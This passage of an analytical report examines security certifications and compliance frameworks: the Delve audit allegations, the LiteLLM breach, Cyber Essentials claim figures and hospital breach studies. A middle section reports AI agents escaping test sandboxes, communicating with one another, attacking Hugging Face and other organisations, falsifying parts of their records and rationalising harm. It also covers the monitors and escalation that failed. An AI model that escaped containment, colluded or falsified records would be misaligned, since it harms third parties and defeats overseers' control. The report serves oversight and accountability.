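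Delve denies the allegations. It says it is an automation platform, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes it as saying "We have never signed an audit report". Delve describes the ready-made documents as templates that help teams record their processes. It has also offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a customer's systems.

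Delve's answer and the central allegation could both be true. A licensed auditor can personally sign a report but still have relied on conclusions that somebody else drafted. The AICPA requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance, so it matters who designed the tests and judged the results. Matching text is weaker evidence than it sounds, because SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard language and customers of one platform start from the same templates. Matching test results across hundreds of companies would be much harder to explain. The auditors' working papers could settle the point if they show what the auditors examined, when, and what they found.

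Whether a template becomes fabricated evidence depends partly on the customer. Draft board minutes are harmless if the board meets and somebody corrects them, but false if the board never met. DeepDelver admits that the author's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. If that account is right, some customers were also responsible for what their documents claimed.

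None of these accounts reports a ruling by a regulator or court, or disciplinary action by a professional body, against Delve or the auditors. Insight Partners, which led Delve's $32 million funding round, removed an article praising the company, but this is weak evidence because an investor might do that to avoid embarrassment even if the claims are false. DeepDelver is anonymous and has a customer's grievance, while Delve's business depends on people believing its denial.

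The allegations also don't establish that LiteLLM's own reports were false. Its auditors may have signed without testing much, or they may have done an honest audit that didn't cover the release pipeline. The three weaknesses could have survived either kind of audit, so the breach doesn't help determine which happened.

### Recertification after the breach

LiteLLM paused new releases, replaced its credentials and hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate. Veria Labs, an outside firm, reviewed LiteLLM's last 20 releases and found no sign of the malware. LiteLLM began splitting its pipeline into isolated parts for testing, scanning and publishing, and by March 30 it had released version 1.83.0 through the new system. Dholakia and Jaff also advertised for a security engineer, which suggests that the company had too few people to maintain these controls.

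On the same day, TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM was leaving Delve, according to Digital Today. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced recertification for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and said that LiteLLM was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later said the process was complete, with validation by an unnamed independent auditor. It mentions only the SOC 2 report, although the original announcement also covered ISO 27001.

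LiteLLM's pipeline changes relate directly to how the attackers got in, and outsiders can verify some of them. For example, LiteLLM signs its new Docker images, so users can check that an image came from the company. How useful the new SOC 2 report is for judging this risk depends on whether the auditor tested the pipeline. Customers can find out by reading the report's system description and list of tests.

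### Why breached suppliers give a distorted picture

Nobody can estimate from the LiteLLM case how often certificates fail, because case reports leave out certified suppliers that attackers never breached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 AI suppliers are certified, and that attackers breach 2% of the certified suppliers and 6% of the others. That makes 18 breaches at certified suppliers and 6 at the rest. Certified suppliers then account for three-quarters of the breaches, although each faces only a third of the risk of an uncertified one. A collection of cases would make the certificate look useless, and only breach rates for both groups could show otherwise.

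The cases that become public are also unusual. LiteLLM's malware crashed a machine, but attacks that don't crash anything may stay hidden for months. Most organisations affected by an attack never describe what happened. Reporters probably asked who had certified LiteLLM because Delve was already in the news, and they might not have asked a month earlier.

A more informative case would be a supplier whose certificate nobody disputes and whose public audit report shows whether the failed control was in scope. Such cases are hard to study because suppliers usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack describes how attackers later poisoned the Python package of the AI developer Mistral AI, in a campaign that also hit 65 packages from the automation company UiPath. Outsiders would need to see each company's audit scope to judge whether an auditor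 should have examined how it publishes its software.

### A security product with controls but little paperwork

Companies can also have the opposite problem, with working controls that nobody has documented. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) follows one product's preparations for this new law, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. The duty to report serious incidents and actively exploited flaws has applied since September 2026, and the main security requirements apply from December 2027.

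The product, SEUXDR, comes from Clone Systems, a small security company in Cyprus. It collects security alerts from a customer's computers, and a language model chooses how to respond to them within preset limits. Six engineers began in October 2025 by deciding what counted as part of the product, then gathered evidence from scanners and existing records, matched risks to controls and policies, and listed what was missing.

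Koutidis and colleagues identified 30 risks, 26 of them high or critical, and matched them to 65 controls. Ten of these controls were specific to AI, such as human approval of the model's actions and a tested way to switch it off. They report that most gaps were in documentation. Typically the control existed, but nobody had approved the policy or filed the evidence. They conclude that engineering-led small companies need paperwork and reporting procedures more than new controls.

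That conclusion gives too much weight to the paperwork explanation. Their own list of gaps includes an inventory of suppliers, a schedule for checking outside components, hardening of administrator access, and "release gates", checks that a new version must pass before publication. These are security work, even if they also produce documents. Two of them are directly relevant to attacks like the one on LiteLLM, where nobody had locked an outside scanner to a specific version and the attackers could publish without passing the company's checks.

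The rehearsal is the most convincing part of the study. The team invented a flaw that attackers were supposedly already using and worked through the steps for notifying the EU, which requires an early warning within 24 hours. They finished well within that limit but found problems that would have mattered in a real incident: only one person had the account for the reporting portal, there was no template for telling customers, and nobody had written down who gave legal approval. The team fixed these problems within a week. An inspection of settings would not have found them, and a written policy of reporting incidents within 24 hours would have hidden them.

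The evidence comes from Clone Systems itself, which makes SEUXDR and employs three of the five authors. The company also develops CYBERFORT, the compliance software used in the study. No outside auditor reviewed the results, though the law allows the company to assess this product itself. The product's declaration of conformity was still waiting for legal review. The team addressed 27 of the 42 objectives that CYBERFORT counts in the act. The rehearsal tested how quickly staff could report an attack, not whether the product would withstand one.

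Some of the new paperwork would still be useful during an attack. As part of the exercise, Clone Systems listed every software component in the product, and the team could use the list to trace a newly discovered flaw to the affected part of the system. On March 24, a company with an up-to-date list could have searched it for LiteLLM within minutes. At FutureSearch, a machine crash led an engineer to discover that a plugin had installed the malicious version.

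## Security commitments and incidents at frontier AI developers

A supplier like LiteLLM takes its security requirements from outside standards, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, largely write their own in published policies and promises to governments. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Both then reported which safeguards had been missing, so outsiders can compare the promises with what happened.

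### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple followed in 2024. Among other things, they promised to protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models with cybersecurity measures, safeguards against malicious insiders and limits on staff access. The White House set up no mechanism for checking whether they did.

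Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

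Three of the indicators concern model weights: whether the company has security practices for them, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. The 16 companies could earn 48 points in total, so a score of 17% is about eight points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned all eight, out of a possible 15, so even these five had documented only about half of what they promised.

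A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, and the company may still have guarded its weights well. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may keep quiet about its insider-threat programme to avoid helping thieves, and some of the 16 did little model development of their own. The scores can also be too high. A company could earn a point by describing a programme that works poorly, and a breach reported only by the press could not lower its score, because the researchers used only the companies' own disclosures.

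### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The original version relied on what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain capability levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

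Anthropic groups its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". When it activated level 3 (ASL-3), it explained that the security part aims to prevent the theft of model weights. Its 2024 plans, still on the policy's web page (Anthropic (2026)), included requiring several people to approve any access to the weights and using decoy weight files to expose intruders. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding. In May 2025, the month it first released models with ASL-3 safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence. Anthropic publicly recorded the change, but narrowing a standard's scope makes it easier to meet without improving security.

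Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February 24, is a complete rewrite. It separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". For models that could help expert teams create new weapons of this kind, it recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights, but Anthropic itself plans only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It has since revised the threshold for new weapons.

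Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that overall risk depends on several developers. If the careful ones paused while others carried on, it argues, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. A critic could answer that a company is most likely to want an exception when competition is fiercest, which is also when a firm promise would matter most. The rewrite also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken a promise, since the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments". In April, Anthropic reported that it had met one of those goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects. This is progress, but the projects will not make the weights safer until they produce results.

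In exchange, the rewrite requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August edition, in which Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on some of its contractors' use from May 2025 to April 2026. Such classifiers are part of the ASL-3 protections, so for eleven months Anthropic had adopted the safeguard but implemented it only in part. The policy did not prevent this gap, but its reporting requirement led Anthropic to disclose it.

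### Warnings at OpenAI before the breach

When OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems, it switches off some of the safeguards in its products, because a model that refuses would look less capable than it is. The safety of the test then depends on the sandbox, an isolated environment. In July 2026, agents in such a test escaped through previously unknown flaws in supporting software, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

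OpenAI already had several controls that might have stopped the Hugging Face incident, but it had not applied them to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test lacked the standing instructions, review models and classifiers used in the company's customer products. OpenAI also monitored models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts, on many of its most advanced training runs and most internal coding work, but not on this evaluation. An audit of the systems where OpenAI used these controls could have found all of them working.

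Warnings also came well before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and closed the known route, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again by another route. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

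Detection therefore worked two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but escalation failed. This weakens OpenAI's reassuring finding that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, because the staff on call in June had far more notice than that. OpenAI also ran this check after using its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors, so the result may overstate how well they work. The same caveat applies, to a lesser degree, to its finding that the production setup can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

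METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, did not test these claims. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. The company's remediation plans were outside their scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says its report notes every important redaction. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its report is good evidence of what the agents did. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record, which is a warning for anyone who relies on monitoring.

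### Tests that Anthropic believed were sealed

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The tests took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

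Nobody properly checked the connection before the tests began, and nobody watched the logs in real time. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviews a random share *s* of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of six bad runs is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶. That is about 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. If the sample did include a bad run, the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

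In April, Anthropic started a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had been relying on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

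In a 2024 plan, Anthropic wrote that some partners, such as safety testers, would need reduced safeguards, and that it would vet them for trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. It called this vetting a compensating control. But a trustworthy partner can leave a connection open by mistake, and vetting cannot detect that.

Closing the connection would not have solved everything either. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access. In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developer intends. By the end of August it also named two alignment problems: models had explained away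 evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

The July incidents involved no stolen weights, so they lay largely outside Anthropic's security commitments. The security goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to prevent theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Harm that models cause by themselves comes under alignment, and the sabotage threshold in version 3.0 concerns actions that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic could plausibly say that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. But three organisations still lost control of some of their data or systems, and the distinction would matter little to them.

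### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped commercially important work. OpenAI halted the evaluation on July 20, shut down all work with the model family most responsible by July 23, and later paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks on models it intended to release. On August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23, the day its review began, and then paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

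OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning training and evaluations that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack. For its more capable Astra-class models, the rule covers all use with tools. When a severe alert arrives, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop. An outsider with access to the alert log could check whether OpenAI follows the rule, which makes it a better commitment than most from 2023.

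Anthropic built a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts before they run and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to commit to a set of practices, including denying internet access by default, checking the environment before every evaluation, stating explicit limits in the instructions, and confirming that each task has a solution. The last practice matters because a model without a legitimate way to finish a task has more reason to look for another way. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and that those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones that agents discussed with each other.

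### Ten federal practices

The joint practices of October 16 from NIST, NSA and CISA mainly address organisations that train or evaluate AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The National Law Review summarises all ten, and most have a clear counterpart in the summer's events:

| Stage | Practices | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls on the assumption that agents will find gaps; prepare staff and assess risks before starting | Anthropic and Irregular did not notice that the test machines had internet access |
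| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test the monitors and protect them from the agents | OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluation |
| Respond | Preserve and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity | OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8 |
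| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly | OpenAI and Anthropic notified the organisations they could reach and published reports |

The fit is close partly because the agencies wrote the guide after the failures, so it does not prove that the practices would prevent the next failure. For recovery, the agencies suggest replaying an incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. At OpenAI, a replay in early July could have confirmed that the known route was closed, but agents then used a different flaw. Limiting every outgoing connection, which is part of the preparation stage, would probably have helped more.

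The practices are not entirely new, either. ExecutiveGov notes that they draw on NIST's existing guidance for handling cyber incidents, and the agencies mapped them to the Cybersecurity Framework. A developer that had applied this guidance to its test environments would already have had rules for escalating alerts and restarting compromised systems. The agencies' definition of a control incident could make a bigger difference. Agents at OpenAI were bypassing the company's restrictions in late May, weeks before any outside organisation suffered harm, and this would arguably have counted as a control incident. A shared definition makes it harder for staff to treat such an event as just odd behaviour in a test.

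The National Law Review expects these voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadline for the related changes to its general incident guidance.

### Failure to prevent, or success in disclosing

The evidence weighs against the claim that the developers' frameworks prevent incidents. Safeguards that the companies had described publicly did not apply where the most dangerous work was done, and their policies concentrated on thieves and malicious users, whereas the intruder in these cases was the model itself. OpenAI's top score for its White House commitments would have been a poor guide to the security of its test environments in 2026. The indicators Wang and colleagues used for that score did not cover this kind of failure.

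Defenders of the frameworks can point out that within weeks OpenAI and Anthropic had both published damaging reports about themselves and paused valuable work, but it is less clear that the frameworks caused this. In February, Anthropic had dropped its firm commitment to pause, and it paused in July anyway. Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 helped OpenAI connect its own alert to the breach, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic calls the review proactive because the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

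Internal discipline probably made the most difference in record-keeping. Anthropic could search 141,006 runs only because it had kept the transcripts, and OpenAI could reconstruct months of activity for the same reason. A developer that kept no such records, or never searched them, would have had nothing to disclose. Anthropic was nearly in that position until July 23. That day, it also updated its public page on how it meets its voluntary commitments (Anthropic (2026)), while the evidence of three breaches was still in its files.

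## Whether certified organisations have fewer breaches

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of breach rates between organisations that follow an AI security framework and similar organisations that don't. IBM's figures on companies with and without access controls on AI come closest, but they don't cover certification.

Security schemes for ordinary IT are older than those for AI, and insurers and researchers have counted claims or breaches among organisations that joined some of them, with mixed results. The UK government cites 92% fewer insurance claims among holders of one certificate, but a nine-year study of US hospitals found that those with more security tools had more breaches.

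### The source of the 92% figure

Cyber Essentials is the UK certification scheme for five basic security controls. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W traces it to government investigations of attacks on several large organisations. The investigators judged that at least one of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. For the basic certificate, a company assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers.

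Anne W, who heads industry assurance at the NCSC, says the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free cyber insurance that accompanies the certificate. It found that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim than uncertified ones. Ministers have gone further. In the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cyber security minister said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security. Narayan (2026), a minister at DSIT, told Parliament in January 2026 that the scheme was "shown to reduce the likelihood" of a claim by 92%. The insurer's figure is a difference between two groups, which the certificate may or may not have caused.

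The government cannot check the figure against its own records. A month earlier, Narayan (2025) said in *Cybercrime*, a written answer, that the government knows which organisations hold the certificate but not whether they reported an incident in the past 12 months. In an older answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the government said it doesn't have the number of insurance payouts either, because the insurance is a commercial arrangement.

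The missing counts matter because claims are rare. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports just over 31,000 certificate holders in February 2024. In a survey for the government's evaluation of the scheme, 55% of current and past holders said they had qualified for the free insurance and taken it, which would mean about 17,000 insured organisations. If 0.12% of them would normally make a claim, the rate the insurer At-Bay has reported for its own customers, about 20 claims would be expected. Two claims instead of 20 would be a 90% reduction, but with so few claims the true reduction could be anywhere from about 64% to 99%. The insurer may have far more claims than this, but readers can't tell without the counts.

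Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites an earlier and better-defined figure from the NCSC. In 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. Because the policy was the same, differences in coverage don't explain the gap, but other differences between the organisations could. The evaluation gives no claim counts for this figure either.

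The free policy also pays only up to £25,000, and it is open only to UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million that have certified their whole organisation. Some holders told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had insurance with a higher limit. After a serious attack, they might well claim on that insurance instead, and the attack would not appear in the 92% figure if it counts only claims on the free policy. The figure is also weak evidence about large companies, since most of them are above the turnover limit.

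### Well-run firms and the certificate

Selection bias is a more general problem. It arises when the organisations that obtain a certificate already differ from the ones that don't. For example, assume that well-run firms have a 2% chance of making a claim in any year, that badly run firms have a 10% chance, and that the certificate has no effect at all. Well-run firms are more likely to seek the certificate and to pass, so 80% of certified firms are well run, compared with 20% of the others. The yearly claim rates are then:

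certified firms: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

other firms: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

Certified firms make 57% fewer claims (1 − 3.6/8.4), although the certificate does not protect them. An insurer could still use certification to set prices, because safer firms are more likely to be certified. But a government that required every firm to get certified would not prevent any claims.

Selection can only explain so much, however. If every certified firm were well run and every other firm badly run, the rates would be 2% and 10%, a gap of 80%. For a useless certificate to go with 92% fewer claims, the riskiest firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as the safest. It is possible to work backwards from the reported gaps to the real effect, if the certificate lowers every holder's risk by the same proportion:

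| Reported gap in claims | Real effect if 80% of certified and 20% of other firms are well run | Real effect if all certified and no other firms are well run |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 0% |
| 92% | 81% | 60% |

If the 92% is accurate, selection alone is unlikely to explain it, though it could just about explain the 80%. This assumes a fivefold difference between good and bad firms, which is large but not absurd. The insurance broker Marsh found that organisations using "hardening techniques", which remove unnecessary ways into a system, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

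Organisations that hold Cyber Essentials are probably unusual. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had the certificate in early 2024. Holders rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified. They also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway. Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that holders may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure", though it also suspects that they are overconfident.

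The lighting manufacturer Marl International, one of its case studies, shows how both explanations can be true of one company. Marl found in its first self-assessment that it already met around 90% of the requirements. When it later moved up to Cyber Essentials Plus, the outside assessor found things that "weren't quite right", and Marl fixed them. Marl was therefore already fairly secure before it was certified, and the testing made it somewhat more secure.

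Of the certified organisations surveyed, 35% first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. These organisations aren't necessarily especially careful about security, so this probably weakens the selection effect. But companies that bid for government work may differ in other ways, such as having staff who are used to compliance.

### Biases in the other direction

Breach rates can also make certified organisations look less secure than they are. DSIT found that 42% of UK businesses with fewer than ten employees had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 69% of large businesses. Large businesses have more accounts and computers to attack, and they may have more staff looking for breaches. They are also far more likely to hold Cyber Essentials, so a simple comparison could show more breaches among certified businesses even if the certificate helped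 every one of them.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of research on security controls, points out that banks and other financial firms invest in strong controls and still have many incidents because attackers target them. The review also describes a study of hosting companies, which rent out space for websites. The number of internet addresses and domains that each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

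Breaches can also lead to certificates. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years. ISMS.online's *Closing the resilience gap*, a compliance vendor's summary of the research, reports that organisations that had suffered an incident were more likely to make improvements afterwards, including in incident response, supply chain risk and board involvement. Those without an incident did not seem to make proactive changes. If some of the organisations that improved then got certified, a survey that asked about certificates and past breaches at the same time would link the two and make certification look useless. A survey that follows organisations over time can at least show which came first.

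Studying imaginary companies can avoid all of these biases. Such and colleagues invented four company networks and drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand. Of the 200, 137 potentially affected the companies, and the Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. Pye Tait Consulting cites a similar figure, 99%, from an earlier report by Such and colleagues. But Woods and Seymour note that the researchers assumed companies install updates promptly, which many do not. Attackers also don't choose vulnerabilities at random, and only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited. The 98.5% figure is reasonable evidence that the five controls address the right kinds of weakness, but it doesn't measure a reduction in breaches.

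### Thin evidence on ISO 27001

There is much less evidence on the international standard ISO 27001, and most of it covers who holds the certificate and which controls they have. In the first wave of its longitudinal survey, the UK government found that 19% of large businesses complied with the standard, compared with 14% of medium-sized ones, so the size problem applies here too.

The evaluation of Cyber Essentials included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls, which are a basic technical minimum. The answers are self-reported, and with so few respondents the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 55%. These organisations may still have complied with ISO 27001, because it certifies a management process. But a buyer who takes the certificate as proof that the basic controls are in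 place would sometimes be wrong.

### Hospitals with more tools and more breaches

US hospitals have provided some of the best data, because researchers can combine public breach reports with detailed records of the technology each hospital uses. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted 938 breaches. They also counted how many of up to ten security technologies, including firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection, each hospital used each year.

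The researchers expected hospitals with more security tools to have fewer breaches, but found that they had more. Their explanation is that some hospitals adopt the tools only symbolically, while others, the "substantive" adopters, build them into their daily work.

Nobody can directly observe which hospitals' adoption is symbolic, so Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over the years. Six of the seven characteristics they associated with symbolic adoption predicted a hospital's group as expected. Hospitals in the "symbolic" group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, religious, slower to take up new technology and members of smaller hospital chains. Teaching hospitals, which they had also expected to be symbolic, were more often in the other group.

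In the symbolic group, each additional security tool was associated with breach odds that grew about 6% faster every year. In the substantive group, this growth was smaller and not statistically significant. At an average number of tools, the predicted risk rose steeply for symbolic hospitals and stayed almost flat for the others after 2006. Angst and colleagues conclude that hospitals benefit from security tools only when they integrate them into their routines, and that this takes time.

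This conclusion is plausible, but the study's support for it is weaker than it seems. The model identified the symbolic group by its rising breach risk, so the rise is not evidence that symbolic adoption causes breaches. The argument therefore depends on the hospitals' characteristics, but small, old, for-profit hospitals could equally have tight budgets or outdated equipment. In these data, a hospital that wants good security but cannot afford the staff would look much the same as one that only wants to appear secure.

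The estimates also don't show that the tools worked for substantive adopters. Adding up the published coefficients for 2013 gives roughly 70% higher odds of a breach for each additional tool in the substantive group and 40% higher odds in the symbolic group, though the second figure is imprecise. Since the tools did not do better among substantive adopters, the gap between the groups must come mostly from other differences between them. One likely reason for the higher odds in both groups is that large hospitals buy more tools and have more records to lose, and the model does not seem to adjust for size when it relates tools to breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers, and intrusion detection probably also reveals breaches that other hospitals miss.

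The breach count is another problem. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals shared a patient index with the rest of their chain. The yearly total rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007, which a few incidents at large chains could explain. Angst and colleagues note that they found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study found 234 using the same breach databases.

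The symbolic group was also probably small. About 2% of hospitals had a breach in 2013, but the two groups' predicted risks for that year differ by 38 percentage points in the model. Both figures can be right only if about 5% of hospitals or fewer were symbolic. The study is therefore weak evidence that most organisations that adopt security measures do so only for appearance.

### Hospitals that attested

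Hospitals in that study could count as adopters without a certificate. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied attestation, which is closer to certification. Under a US programme to encourage electronic health records, hospitals attested that they had met a set of "meaningful use" standards, some of which were about protecting patient data. Kwon and Johnson paired attesting hospitals with similar ones that had not attested, and compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. This controls for fixed differences between hospitals, such as one having always been better run.

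The effect depended on the type of breach. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but saw no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by staff.

This is better evidence than the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials that an assurance scheme can change outcomes, and it suggests the effect is modest. But it is hard to credit attestation alone, because these hospitals were adopting electronic records at about the same time. Staff getting used to a new records system could easily explain the early rise in accidents, and the fall in breaches by outsiders might owe something to new software replacing old.

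*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals to study how compliance and breaches affect each other. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches damaged compliance, but "compliance does not affect actual security". The study measured how compliant hospitals believed they were, not what an auditor would have found. Critics of frameworks could cite this result, but defenders could reply that these hospitals already did what the rules required, which left little for compliance to improve.

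### Controls that go with fewer claims

Certificates bundle many controls, and some probably matter much more than others. Woods and Seymour set out to rank the controls, collecting 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that linked security measures at real organisations to outcomes such as insurance claims, ransomware incidents or infected computers.

Reducing the number of ways into a system ranked first, and installing security updates quickly second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with a single unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to. Both results fit the concern about old systems in the UK government.

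The findings are harder to reconcile for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of an attacker taking over an account by 99%. Marsh tested eleven controls across whole organisations and found it the least effective. Marsh's result may reflect companies that switched it on for only some of their staff. Marsh's clients may also be larger organisations that attract attackers able to get around it. If the first explanation is right, two companies could truthfully tick the same box on a certification form and have very different levels of protection.

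Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that rules requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than their evidence because the studies compare controls and don't test the effect of requiring them. In one study, a survey of Israeli firms, companies that reported having six easy controls, such as a strong password policy and up-to-date systems, were much less likely to report an attack in the past year (42%, compared with 80%). The companies gave yes-or-no answers about their controls, much like the answers a certificate relies on. The survey has the same weaknesses as other self-reports, but it suggests that simply having basic controls makes some difference.

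Selection bias affects this research as well. Organisations with multi-factor authentication were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69%, compared with 81%), although the control does not help a company restore its files. The likely reason is that they are better prepared in general, with good recovery plans. Commercial bias is also a risk, because the industry studies had no academic peer review and Microsoft was assessing its own product. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the top measures in their ranking, such as careful configuration and prompt updates, are hard for security companies to sell.

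### What carries over to AI

Much of this should also apply to the ordinary IT that an AI system runs on. The next table gives figures from Woods and Seymour's review and shows how the controls apply to the office assistant.

| Control | Result in ordinary IT | Bearing on the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 times less likely to claim | Applies to the servers and cloud services it runs on |
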